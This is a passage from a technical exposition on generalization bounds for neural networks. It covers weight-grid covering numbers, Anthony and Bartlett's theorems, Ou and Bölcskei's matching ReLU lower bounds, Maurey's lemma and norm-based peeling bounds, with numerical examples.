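With the input fixed, the network's output is a function of its weights. In the one-weight network $x\mapsto ax$, changing $a$ by $t$ changes the output by $|x|t$, so the Lipschitz constant in $a$ is $|x|$. This Lipschitz property lets us turn a grid of weights into a cover of the functions. Petersen and Zech state the general principle that if the map from weights to functions has Lipschitz constant $C$, a cover of the weights at accuracy $\varepsilon$ gives a cover of the functions at accuracy $C\varepsilon$, with no more elements.

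**The output as a function of the input.** With the weights fixed, the Lipschitz constant of $x\mapsto ax$ is $|a|$. For a deep network, the constant is at most the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. This product is a factor in the spectral bound.

The class of all functions with Lipschitz constant $C$ in the input includes those that small networks cannot compute. On a bounded region with $d$ input dimensions, its metric entropy grows like $(C/\varepsilon)^d$. This is because the region can be divided into about $(C/\varepsilon)^d$ cells with sides of about $\varepsilon/C$, and a function in the class can rise or dip by about $\varepsilon$ in each cell independently of the others.

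Petersen and Zech use this last class to explain how very large networks can still perform well on new data. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/w$, the network's Lipschitz constant in the input doesn't depend on the width $w$. All such networks then belong to one class of Lipschitz functions, whose entropy doesn't depend on the number of weights. However, the resulting error bound decreases only as $m^{-1/(d+2)}$. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this factor is about 0.986, so the bound has barely decreased. The rest of this section uses the first meaning, in which the output is a function of the weights.

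### From a grid on the weights to a cover of the functions

Suppose every weight lies in $[-B,B]$ with $B\ge1$, every entry of the input lies in $[-1,1]$, and the activation is the ReLU. For simplicity, let the network have one output and no biases. We measure the size of a vector by its largest entry in absolute value.

1. A unit adds up at most $w$ products of a weight and an input, so each layer multiplies the largest entry by at most $wB$. After $i$ layers, no entry exceeds $(wB)^i$.

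2. Now change the weights of layer $i$ alone, each by at most $\delta$. The inputs to this layer are at most $(wB)^{i-1}$, so its outputs change by at most $w\delta(wB)^{i-1}$. The ReLU never enlarges a difference.

3. The $L-i$ layers above can enlarge this change by at most $(wB)^{L-i}$. The network's output therefore moves by at most $w\delta(wB)^{L-1}$, whichever layer we changed.

4. To get from one network to another whose weights differ from it by at most $\delta$, replace the layers one at a time. After $L$ steps, the output has moved by at most $Lw^LB^{L-1}\delta$.

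5. Give each weight a grid of $\lceil B/\delta\rceil$ values, spaced so that every number in $[-B,B]$ lies within $\delta$ of one of them. For the functions to lie within $\varepsilon$, choose $\delta=\varepsilon/(Lw^LB^{L-1})$.

With $P$ weights, this gives

$$\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,m)\le P\ln\left\lceil\frac{L(wB)^L}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil.$$

The sample size $m$ doesn't appear on the right, because the cover works for every input in the cube at once. If the network has $k$ outputs and the distance between output vectors is Euclidean, $\varepsilon/\sqrt k$ replaces $\varepsilon$.

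Petersen and Zech change one weight at a time rather than one layer at a time, which puts a factor $P$ inside the logarithm. Their printed theorem also omits a factor of $B$ for each weight, but restoring it would add only $P\ln B$ to the entropy.

### Why the norms end up inside a logarithm

The grid has to be fine. For the ReLU network with 88,500 weights from the previous section, which has $L=3$ and $w=784$, each weight needs about 14 billion grid values when $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. But the metric entropy bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, which is 23.4. Multiplying by the number of weights gives a bound of about 2.1 million.

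Doubling $B$ multiplies the number of grid values per weight by $2^L=8$. This adds only $3\ln2\approx2.1$ to the logarithm and raises the entropy by 9 percent. Written out, the entropy is about

$$P\left(L\ln(wB)+\ln\frac L\varepsilon\right),$$

so the exponent $L$ on the norms turns into a factor $L$ in front of a logarithm. This is a parameter-counting bound: its main factor is the number of weights, and the norms appear only inside the logarithm.

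For ReLU networks with moderate weights, the leading term $PL\ln(wB)$ has about the same order as the pseudo-dimension, $PL\log P$. But the pseudo-dimension bound multiplies $D$ by a logarithm of $m/\varepsilon$, while the grid bound adds $P\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to a term that doesn't depend on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. For two classes and a margin of 1, applying Dudley's integral to the grid bound takes about 1.5 billion examples to bring twice the Rademacher bound below 1. Sign-pattern counting required 37 billion for the same network, but it didn't limit the weights.

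Both figures far exceed the 60,000 images in the standard training set. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the grid's entropy is 21 times that of the trivial cover. Unless the weights are so small that the network's output barely varies, shrinking them cannot close this gap, because the norms appear only inside the logarithm and the entropy still contains $P\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For the same reason, the bound does little to answer the objection from random labels. Even if a network trained on random labels had weights ten times as large as those of a network trained on true labels, the two entropies would differ by only 30 percent here.

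### Anthony and Bartlett's theorem

The factor $wB$ assumes the worst case, in which every weight into a unit has the largest allowed size. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most $V$, a layer can enlarge differences by a factor of at most $V$, which is often much smaller than $wB$. Anthony and Bartlett impose this limit only on the layers after the first.

Their Theorem 14.5 covers networks with at least two layers whose units all have bounded outputs, here in $[-1,1]$. The first layer's activation function must never decrease. In the later layers, the activation function must be Lipschitz with some constant $\rho$, where $\rho V>1$. Sigmoid units satisfy these conditions, as do ReLU units whose outputs are cut off at 1, but plain ReLU units do not. For $\varepsilon\le2$, the uniform covering number in the $\ell_\infty$ distance satisfies

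$$\ln N_\infty(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,m)\le P\ln\frac{4e\,m\,P\,(\rho V)^L}{\varepsilon(\rho V-1)}.$$

When $\rho=1$, this becomes $P\ln\big(4emPV^L/(\varepsilon(V-1))\big)$.

The proof splits the network after the first layer and allows each part half of the error. In the later layers, every weight lies in $[-V,V]$, so a grid covers them as before. Each layer adds a new error and multiplies the old one by at most $\rho V$. The total error is a geometric series, $1+\rho V+(\rho V)^2+\cdots$, whose sum has $\rho V-1$ in the denominator.

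The first layer's weights are unbounded, so no finite grid can cover them, but the layer's functions still have a finite cover on $m$ points. A first-layer unit with $n$ inputs applies a non-decreasing function to a weighted sum, so its pseudo-dimension is at most $n$. The bound from the previous section then gives a cover of at most $(2em/\varepsilon')^n$ functions for each unit, where $\varepsilon'$ is the accuracy that the first layer needs. The theorem depends on $m$ because of this step. If the first-layer weights and the inputs were also bounded, a grid could cover every layer and $m$ would disappear.

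In the constant $4e$, the $e$ comes from the pseudo-dimension bound, one factor of 2 from the length of the interval $[-1,1]$, and the other from splitting the error in half.

For sigmoid networks, the theorem gives a much better bound than sign-pattern counting. The standard sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so $\rho=1/4$. If the 88,500-weight network has sigmoid units, with $V=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $m=60{,}000$, the metric entropy is at most 2.6 million. With $V=100$, the bound is 3.0 million. The pseudo-dimension bound for this network was $3.2\times10^{14}$.

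Anthony and Bartlett also turn their theorem into a bound on the fat-shattering dimension. This is a version of the pseudo-dimension that counts a pattern only if every output clears its threshold by at least $\varepsilon$. It is at most

$$16P\left(L\ln(\rho V)+2\ln(32P)+\ln\frac1{\varepsilon(\rho V-1)}\right),$$

or about 49 million for the same network with $V=10$ and a clearance of 0.1. Most of the huge upper bound for sigmoid networks therefore disappears once tiny differences in output no longer count and the weights above the first layer have a limit.

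### Matching lower bounds for ReLU networks

A grid gives only an upper bound, and a cleverer cover might need far fewer functions. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, show that for fully connected ReLU networks it cannot do much better as the networks grow. They consider all networks with width at most $w$, depth at most $L$, weights and biases in $[-B,B]$, inputs in the unit cube and one output. For $B\ge1$ and $\varepsilon<1/2$, they prove

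$$c\,w^2L\log_2\frac{(w+1)^LB^L}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\log_2N(\varepsilon)\;\le\;30\,w^2L\log_2\frac{(w+1)^LB^L}{\varepsilon},$$

where the lower bound also requires $w$ and $L$ to be at least 60. A network of constant width $w$ has about $w^2L$ weights, so this is again of order $P(L\log(wB)+\log(1/\varepsilon))$.

They measure distance over the whole cube, not on $m$ points. Their result holds for several distances, including the mean absolute difference, the root-mean-square difference and the maximum. On a large sample spread evenly over the cube, the $\ell_2$ distance is close to the root-mean-square difference over the whole cube.

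The upper bound comes from the same kind of grid. For the lower bound, Ou and Bölcskei look for many networks, each more than $2\varepsilon$ from every other. No ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can contain two of them, so every cover needs at least as many balls as there are such networks. The construction uses a single input and divides the layers into two halves.

The first half produces zigzag functions on the interval from 0 to 1, with a number of evenly spaced breakpoints proportional to $w^2L$. The weights can set the height at each breakpoint freely within a small range. The second half only amplifies the result. Each of its layers can multiply the output by about $Bw/2$, so the range of possible heights grows like a power of $(wB)^L$. Each breakpoint therefore has on the order of $(wB)^{cL}/\varepsilon$ distinguishable heights, for some constant $c$, and the logarithm of the number of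 functions is of order $w^2L\,(L\log(wB)+\log(1/\varepsilon))$, as required.

The constants are too far apart for the result to be very informative about any particular network. The proof gives $c=1/92{,}160{,}000$, so the two bounds differ by a factor of almost 3 billion. For $w=L=60$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the lower bound on $\log_2N$ is 0.84 and the upper bound is about 2.3 billion. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants to keep the proof simple and expect they can be improved.

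The amplification makes the networks' outputs enormous, but the ramp loss used for classification is the same for all margins above $\gamma$. The lower bound therefore applies to the outputs and not directly to the ramp losses. The lower bound is consistent with the pseudo-dimension bound, which has no term that grows with $B$, because the pseudo-dimension bound applies only to functions with values in $[0,1]$.

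### Sparse and rounded weights

If at most $s$ of the $P$ weights are nonzero, a cover needs grid values only for those weights, together with a list of their positions. There are at most $(eP/s)^s$ possible lists, so the entropy is roughly

$$s\left(\ln\frac{eP}s+\ln\frac{L(wB)^L}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For small $s$, this is far below the entropy of the full class. Ou and Bölcskei also prove upper and lower bounds for sparse networks, which again agree up to constant factors.

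When the weights can take only $q$ different values, the class is finite, and Ou and Bölcskei bound the base-2 logarithm of the number of networks by $5w^2L\log_2q$. Since the class covers itself, its entropy never exceeds this bound, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The lower bound also limits how coarsely one can round the weights. Suppose that for every network with weights in $[-B,B]$, there is a network of the same size with rounded weights whose output is within $\kappa$ of the original. Then there must be enough rounded networks to cover the original class at an accuracy of about $\kappa$. Ou and Bölcskei deduce that each weight needs on the order of $L\log_2(wB)+\log_2(1/\kappa)$ bits. Rounding to an evenly spaced grid achieves this order. For the 88,500-weight ReLU network with $B=1$, the grid above uses about 34 bits per weight and keeps the output within 0.1 of the original. These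 results are about the worst network in the class, and many networks may tolerate much coarser rounding.

The same reasoning limits compression. No class of much smaller networks can contain every network of width $w$ and depth $L$. Smaller networks can approximate them all to within a small error only if their weights are allowed to be far larger. As $w^2L$ shrinks, the logarithm of the weight limit has to grow to compensate.

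### Regression without the extra logarithms

Regression estimates an unknown function $g$ from $m$ noisy examples $y_i=g(x_i)+\text{noise}$. Ou and Bölcskei take $g$ to be any function on $[0,1]$ with values in $[-1,1]$ and Lipschitz constant 1. They fit a ReLU network by least squares and show that its expected squared error is at most a constant times $m^{-2/3}$, the best rate any method can achieve. The best earlier bound for deep fully connected networks had an extra factor of $(\ln m)^6$. With 60,000 examples, that factor is about 1.8 million, while $m^{2/3}$ is about 1,500.

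The proof balances two errors. If some network in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of $g$, the expected squared error is at most of order

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon^2)+1}{m}.$$

The networks have a fixed width, weights in $[-1,1]$, outputs cut off at $-1$ and 1, and a depth $L$ of order $m^{1/6}$. They can approximate every possible $g$ with an error of order $1/L^2=m^{-1/3}$, which makes the first term of order $m^{-2/3}$. By the grid bound, their metric entropy is of order $L^2=m^{1/3}$, and dividing this by $m$ also gives $m^{-2/3}$.

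The earlier proof needed arbitrarily large weights to reach the same approximation error. No finite grid covers such weights, so the proof relied on the VC-dimension, which introduced the additional logarithms. Ou and Bölcskei avoid these logarithms by using networks that approximate equally well with weights of magnitude at most 1.

A comparison of entropies also shows that this approximation error is the best possible. The class of all one-dimensional Lipschitz functions has metric entropy of order $1/\varepsilon$. If networks with weights in $[-1,1]$ approximate all of them to within $\varepsilon$, the networks' own entropy must be at least of this order:

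$$\frac1\varepsilon\lesssim w^2L\left(L\log w+\log\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

Hence $\varepsilon$ cannot be smaller than a constant times $1/(w^2L^2\log w)$, and the best known construction achieves this bound. An earlier VC-dimension argument left a gap of $\log L$.

### Permuting hidden units

The grid includes many functions more than once. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A hidden layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orders, so most functions appear at least $n!$ times in the space of weights.

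Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, uses this to shrink the cover. It is enough to consider networks whose biases appear in descending order within each hidden layer, because every network has a reordered copy with this property. These networks fill only $1/n!$ of the weight space for a layer of $n$ units. For a network with one hidden layer, $d$ inputs of total Euclidean length at most 1 and ReLU units, the bound is

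$$N(\varepsilon)\le\frac1{n!}\left(\frac{32B^2\sqrt d\,n}{\varepsilon}\right)^P.$$

For deeper networks, Shen divides by the product of the factorials of all the hidden widths.

With $n=2$ the reduction is a factor of 2. With $n=128$ it is about $4\times10^{215}$, which Shen compares with the number of atoms in the known universe, about $10^{82}$. But the bound on test error depends on the metric entropy, which is the logarithm of the covering number. For 784 inputs, 128 hidden units, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the network has 100,609 weights and biases. Its metric entropy falls from about 1,403,800 to 1,403,300, a reduction of 496, or 0.035 percent.

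The saving is generally small for wide networks. For a hidden layer of $w$ units, $\ln(w!)$ is about $w\ln w$, while the roughly $w^2$ weights entering the layer contribute about $w^2L\ln(wB)$ to the entropy. The relative saving is therefore at most about $1/(wL)$.

Other symmetries make little difference. In a tanh network, one can reverse the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit without changing the function. This would divide the size of the cover by another $2^{128}$ and reduce its natural logarithm by 89. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. At best, this removes about one free parameter per hidden unit, or 128 of the 100,609. Shen notes that even the improved bound grows with the number of parameters and can be vacuous for very large networks.

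### Convolutional networks

Weight sharing reduces the number of weights much more. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and filters of 3 by 3 pixels has 36,864 weights. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the matrix of the same layer would have about 4.3 billion entries, most of them zero and the rest copies of the filter weights.

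The grid needs to cover only the 36,864 filter weights. Each unit has at most $9\times64=576$ inputs, so the layer multiplies the largest entry by at most $576B$. The basic proof then works with $576B$ in place of $wB$, and neither this factor nor the number of weights depends on the image size.

Philip Long and Hanie Sedghi developed this approach into a bound on the test error of convolutional networks. Their bound replaces the factor $L\ln(wB)$ with a measure of how far the weights move during training. This measure uses the spectral norm of a layer's matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. Suppose every layer starts with a spectral norm of 1 and training changes the matrix of layer $i$ by at most $\beta_i$ in spectral norm. The layer's new norm is at most $1+\beta_i\le e^{\beta_i}$, so the product over all layers is at most $e^\beta$,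 where $\beta=\beta_1+\cdots+\beta_L$. The bound depends on the logarithm of this product, which is at most $\beta$.

The gap between training and test error is then at most of order $\sqrt{P(\beta+\ln(1/\gamma))/m}$ for margins $\gamma$ below 1, where $P$ counts each filter weight once. Depth has no separate effect on the bound, so a very deep network whose weights barely move from their starting values has a much smaller bound than the basic grid gives. But $P$ still multiplies the whole expression under the square root, and once $\beta$ is 1 or more, the bound is informative only if there are more training examples than filter weights.

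## The norm-based route: sparse approximation under limits on the weights

A cover built from a grid over the weights has to specify every weight. If the weights entering a unit have a small total magnitude, a few well-chosen inputs are enough to approximate the weighted sum of all its inputs. The cover then has to specify only those few, so the bound depends only weakly on the number of weights.

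As in the Lipschitz route, $V$ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit, also called the incoming $\ell_1$ norm. Here it also limits how many inputs a good approximation needs.

### Maurey's lemma

The convex hull of a set is the collection of all weighted averages of its points. Maurey's lemma says that a plain average of a few points of the set comes close to any point in the hull. Suppose every point of a set $G$ has length at most $b$, and $f$ lies in the convex hull of $G$. Then for every $k$ there are points $g_1,\dots,g_k$ in $G$, with repeats allowed, such that

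$$\Big\|f-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^kg_j\Big\|^2\le\frac{b^2-\|f\|^2}{k}.$$

The proof chooses the points at random.

1. Write $f=\sum_i\alpha_if_i$, where each $f_i$ is in $G$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Treat these weights as probabilities, and draw $g_1,\dots,g_k$ independently, choosing $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. The mean of each draw is then exactly $f$.

2. Expand the expected squared distance between the average and $f$:
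$$\mathbb E\Big\|\frac1k\sum_j(g_j-f)\Big\|^2=\frac1{k^2}\sum_{j,l}\mathbb E\langle g_j-f,\,g_l-f\rangle.$$
The draws are independent and have mean $f$, so every term with $j\ne l$ is zero.

3. Each of the $k$ remaining terms equals $\mathbb E\|g_j\|^2-\|f\|^2$, which is at most $b^2-\|f\|^2$. Dividing their sum by $k^2$ gives the right-hand side of the lemma.

4. A random quantity cannot always exceed its mean, so at least one outcome of the draws satisfies the inequality.

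The result does not depend on the dimension of the space or the number of points in the original average. If all the points have length 1, some average of 100 of them lies within 0.1 of $f$, whether $f$ is an average of a thousand points or a billion. Bartlett took the lemma from Andrew Barron, who attributed it to Bernard Maurey.

### The entropy of one unit

Consider a unit that computes $w\cdot x$ from $d$ inputs in $[-1,1]$, with $\sum_i|w_i|\le V$. On a sample of $m$ points, each function is a list of $m$ values, and its length is its root-mean-square size, so lengths match the $\ell_2$ distance of the covering numbers. The function $w\cdot x$ lies in the convex hull of the $2d$ functions $\pm Vx_i$, and each of these has size at most $V$. (If the absolute weights sum to less than $V$, one can split the remainder evenly between $Vx_1$ and $-Vx_1$, which cancel.)

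By Maurey's lemma, $k=\lceil V^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ draws are enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$. Each draw has $2d$ possible results, so there are at most $(2d)^k$ averages, and

$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le\left\lceil\frac{V^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2d).$$

Applying an activation function with slope at most 1 never increases the distance between functions, so the same bound holds for its output.

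With $V=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the sampling bound is about 740 for 784 inputs and rises only to about 1,700 for ten million. Covering the possible weight vectors directly, as in the Lipschitz route, gives about 2,400 for 784 inputs and 30 million for ten million. But with $V=10$ and 784 inputs, sampling gives about 74,000, while the direct cover gives about 4,200. Sampling helps only when $(V/\varepsilon)^2$ is well below the number of weights.

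### Repeating the argument layer by layer

In a deep network, a unit's inputs are the outputs of other units, so we must cover those outputs too. Suppose every unit has outputs in $[-1,1]$ and an activation function with slope at most 1. Let $H_i(\varepsilon)$ be the metric entropy of the functions that a unit in layer $i$ can compute. To cover these functions at accuracy $\varepsilon$, we allow two errors of $\varepsilon/2$ each.

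1. Replace each unit in layer $i-1$ with the nearest function in a cover of accuracy $\varepsilon/(2V)$. The absolute weights sum to at most $V$, so the weighted sum moves by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

2. The new sum lies in the convex hull of functions of size at most $V$. By Maurey's lemma, $(2V/\varepsilon)^2$ draws bring an average within $\varepsilon/2$ of it.

Each draw picks one function from the cover of the layer below. Leaving out rounding and the choice of sign,

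$$H_i(\varepsilon)\le\left(\frac{2V}{\varepsilon}\right)^2H_{i-1}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2V}\right),\qquad H_0=\ln(2d).$$

So every step down the network multiplies the entropy by a number of draws and divides the required accuracy by $2V$. The top layer needs $(2V/\varepsilon)^2$ draws, the one below it $((2V)^2/\varepsilon)^2$, and the first layer $((2V)^L/\varepsilon)^2$. Their product is

$$\frac{(2V)^{2(1+2+\cdots+L)}}{\varepsilon^{2L}}=\frac{(2V)^{L(L+1)}}{\varepsilon^{2L}}.$$

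Each layer contributes a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, which gives the exponent $2L$. The exponent $L(L+1)$ on $2V$ is larger because lower layers need finer approximations and so contribute higher powers of $2V$.

Anthony and Bartlett prove this as their Theorem 14.17. For activation functions with Lipschitz constant $\rho$ and values in $[-1,1]$, with $V\ge1/(2\rho)$ and $\varepsilon\le\rho V$, it states

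$$\log_2N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,m)\le\frac12\left(\frac2\varepsilon\right)^{2L}(2\rho V)^{L(L+1)}\log_2(2d+2).$$

Their classes also allow connections that skip layers. The extra factor of $2^{2L}/2$ leaves room for these connections and for rounding.

The theorem's bound does not depend on the number of weights or the width, so it holds even for infinitely wide layers. But it is very loose for networks of ordinary size. For the sigmoid network with 88,500 weights, with $V=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=1/4$, the theorem bounds the metric entropy by $5.7\times10^{16}$, while covering the weights gave a bound of 2.6 million. A three-layer network would need more than about $10^{15}$ weights for the norm-based bound to be smaller.

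High powers of $1/\varepsilon$ also make the bound sensitive to the margin and the number of classes. For $k$ outputs and a margin of $\gamma$, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani cover each output separately at accuracy $\gamma\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$. With ten classes and a margin of 0.1, this accuracy is about $\varepsilon/63$, and covering all ten outputs this finely multiplies the entropy of a three-layer network by $6.4\times10^{11}$.

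If the first-layer weights have no limit, the recursion can stop one layer earlier. As in the Lipschitz route, each first-layer unit with a non-decreasing activation function still has a cover through its pseudo-dimension, which is about $d$. There are then $L-1$ rounds of sampling, and the entropy is of order

$$\frac{(2V)^{L(L-1)}}{\varepsilon^{2(L-1)}}\;d,$$

up to logarithms. For two layers this is $V^2d/\varepsilon^2$, with any number of hidden units. The VC-dimension of this class is infinite, yet at any fixed accuracy its metric entropy grows only logarithmically with the sample size.

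### From entropy to test error

Theorem 14.17 gives an entropy of the form $C/\varepsilon^{2L}$, where $C$ contains the weight norms and $\ln d$. For two or more layers, this is the third pattern of growth from the first section, with $p=2L$, so

$$\mathrm{Rad}\le\left(4+\frac{12}{L-1}\right)\left(\frac Cm\right)^{1/(2L)}.$$

The error falls only as $m^{-1/(2L)}$. Halving it takes 16 times as many examples for two layers, 64 times as many for three, and about a million times as many for ten. For the three-layer sigmoid network with $V=10$ and a margin of 1, bringing twice the Rademacher bound below 1 takes more than $10^{18}$ examples.

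Part of this slow rate comes from the ramp loss. Bounding the test error to within 1 percent with Dudley's integral requires covers that approximate the ramp loss about that closely, and such fine covers are enormous. Bartlett's original argument avoids them. With two classes, an output at least $\gamma$ away from zero keeps its sign if it changes by less than $\gamma$, so one cover with an accuracy of about $\gamma/2$ in the $\ell_\infty$ distance is enough, however small the target error is.

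Bartlett shows that, with high probability, the error rate is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$ plus a term of order

$$\frac{(cV)^{L(L+1)/2}}{\gamma^L}\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}m},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $c$ is a constant. At a fixed margin, this term falls like $1/\sqrt m$. Dudley's integral gives roughly the $L$-th root of the same expression. A number below 1 is smaller than its own roots, so Bartlett's version is better whenever it is informative at all. Both need enormous samples, because both contain $V^{L(L+1)}$ in the number of examples required.

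Bartlett offered the result as an explanation of why networks often performed well with far fewer training examples than weights. Practitioners had already noticed this, but bounds based on the VC-dimension could not explain it. Training usually minimised the squared distance between the outputs and targets of $-1$ and 1, which pushes outputs away from zero. If the mean squared error on the training set is $\eta$, at most a fraction $\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the examples can have a margin below $\gamma$. For $\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.5$, this bound is 4 percent.

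The other condition is that the weights stay small, so the result supports the common practices of weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the weights grow. But the bound is so loose that it supports Bartlett's explanation only in principle.

### Peeling off layers

A cover is one way to bound Rademacher complexity, but one can also bound it directly. The usual direct method, called peeling, removes the network's layers one at a time from its definition.

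Let $\varphi_i$ be the limit on the Frobenius norm of $A_i$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Suppose the inputs have Euclidean length at most $B_x$, the hidden units are ReLUs, and the network has one output with no activation function. We write $\xi_i$ for the random signs because $\sigma$ denotes the ReLU.

1. The last layer is a single row of weights with length at most $\varphi_L$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest correlation with the signs is at most $\varphi_L$ times the length of the vector $\sum_i\xi_ih(x_i)$, where $h$ gives the outputs of the last hidden layer.

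2. Let $a_j$ be the row of weights into hidden unit $j$. A ReLU satisfies $\sigma(ct)=c\,\sigma(t)$ for positive $c$, so the length of each row comes out as a factor. With $g$ for the outputs of the layer below, the squared length of the vector is
$$\sum_j\|a_j\|^2\Big(\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{a_j}{\|a_j\|}\cdot g(x_i)\Big)\Big)^2.$$
The Frobenius limit fixes the total of the $\|a_j\|^2$. The sum is largest when one unit receives the whole total and all the others receive nothing, so the width of the layer drops out.

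3. This leaves the absolute value of a sum of random signs times the outputs of one unit. The signs are symmetric, so removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2. A standard result, the contraction principle, then removes the ReLU, since a function with slope at most 1 cannot increase Rademacher complexity. Another use of Cauchy–Schwarz takes out the unit's weights as a factor $\varphi_{L-1}$.

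Repeating the last two steps down to the input leaves the length of $\sum_i\xi_ix_i$, whose mean is at most $B_x\sqrt m$. The result is of order

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)\lesssim\frac{2^L\,B_x\prod_i\varphi_i}{\sqrt m}.$$

Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro proved a bound of this form in 2015. It falls like $1/\sqrt m$ at every depth, and the width doesn't appear in it. But the factor $2^L$ grows exponentially with depth even if every Frobenius norm is 1.

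Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, replace $2^L$ with a multiple of $\sqrt L$. They bound the mean of the largest correlation by passing through an exponential. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$m\,\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)\le\frac1\lambda\ln\,\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i\xi_if(x_i)\Big).$$

The peeling now takes place inside the exponential. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but these factors multiply the expectation and end up inside the logarithm, where $\ln(2^L)=L\ln2$. With $Z=\prod_i\varphi_i\cdot\|\sum_i\xi_ix_i\|$, the bound becomes

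$$\frac{L\ln2}\lambda+\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(Z-\mathbb EZ)}+\mathbb EZ.$$

Changing one sign moves $Z$ by at most $2B_x\prod_i\varphi_i$, so $Z$ stays close to its mean, and the middle term is at most $\frac\lambda2mB_x^2\prod_i\varphi_i^2$. A large $\lambda$ shrinks the first term and increases the second. The best choice gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)\le\frac{\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\,B_x\prod_i\varphi_i}{\sqrt m}.$$

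For ten layers, the depth factor falls from 1,024 to 4.7. For fifty layers, it falls from about $10^{15}$ to 9.3.

The same method works with incoming $\ell_1$ norms, and then the activation function need not be a ReLU. If $V_i$ limits the incoming $\ell_1$ norm in layer $i$ and the inputs lie in $[-1,1]$, Golowich and colleagues obtain

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)\le\frac{2\sqrt{L+1+\ln d}\,\prod_iV_i}{\sqrt m}$$

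for activation functions with slope at most 1 that are zero at zero.

This bound uses the same kind of limit as Theorem 14.17 but gives a far better result. The example is again the 88,500-weight network, with $V=10$ in every layer, hidden sigmoids shifted to be zero at zero, and a linear output. The sigmoids have slope at most 1/4, so the two hidden layers reduce the product from 1,000 to 62.5. With two classes and a margin of 1, twice the bound falls below 1 at about 670,000 examples, compared with more than $10^{18}$ for Theorem 14.17 with Dudley's integral. Making the hidden layers a million times wider would not change this figure.

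That is still 11 times the 60,000 images in the standard training set. $V=10$ is also a strict limit for a unit with 784 inputs, since the average absolute weight can be at most 0.013. If $V=100$, the requirement rises to $6.7\times10^{11}$ examples.

### Removing the depth altogether

The factor $\sqrt L$ is not always necessary. Golowich and colleagues give the example of ReLU networks with a single unit in each hidden layer and positive weights above the first layer. Positive factors can be moved inside a ReLU, so all the later weights can be absorbed into the first layer, and each network computes $x\mapsto\sigma(w\cdot x)$ for one vector $w$. The Rademacher complexity of this class depends on the product of the norms but not on the depth.

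This idea extends to wider networks. A matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm, and the two are equal only if the matrix has rank 1, meaning that its output depends on the input only through a single number. Let $\Gamma$ be a positive lower bound on the product of the layers' spectral norms. If the product of their Frobenius norms exceeds $\Gamma$ by only a limited factor, then in a deep network at least one of the first $r$ layers must be close to rank 1.

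Replacing that layer with its nearest rank-1 matrix changes the output by an amount of order $\sqrt{\ln(\prod_i\varphi_i/\Gamma)/r}$, times the input size and the product of spectral norms. Everything above the replaced layer is now a function of one number, and such functions add little complexity. The network therefore behaves like one with at most $r$ layers, and its peeling bound is of order $\sqrt{r/m}$ times the norms. Choosing $r$ close to $\sqrt m$ balances the two errors and gives

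$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)\lesssim B_x\prod_i\varphi_i\cdot\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\prod_i\varphi_i/\Gamma)}{\sqrt m}},\;\sqrt{\frac Lm}\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first option has no explicit dependence on width or depth, but it falls only like $m^{-1/4}$, so it helps only when $L$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt m$. With 60,000 examples, that is about 245 layers.

In both options, the product of norms is the larger problem. Golowich and colleagues point out that if every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the bound still grows like $2^L$. Ordinary layers easily exceed this norm. A 100-by-100 matrix that preserves the length of every vector has a Frobenius norm of 10, so ten such layers contribute a factor of $10^{10}$, even though the network never stretches its input.

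### Comparing peeling bounds with covering bounds

Peeling does not produce a cover, so comparing a peeling bound with a covering bound requires a conversion. The simplest is to turn the covering bound into a Rademacher bound with Dudley's integral, as in the calculation above with 670,000 examples. The contraction principle extends a peeling bound to the ramp loss. With two classes and one output, the ramp loss has slope at most $1/\gamma$, so $\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_\gamma)\le\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)/\gamma$.

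One can also go in the other direction. Sudakov's inequality, a partial converse of Dudley's, says that a class with many well-separated functions must correlate strongly with random noise. In the notation used here, for some constant $c$,

$$\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,m)\le\frac{c\,m\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}\,\sup\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)^2,$$

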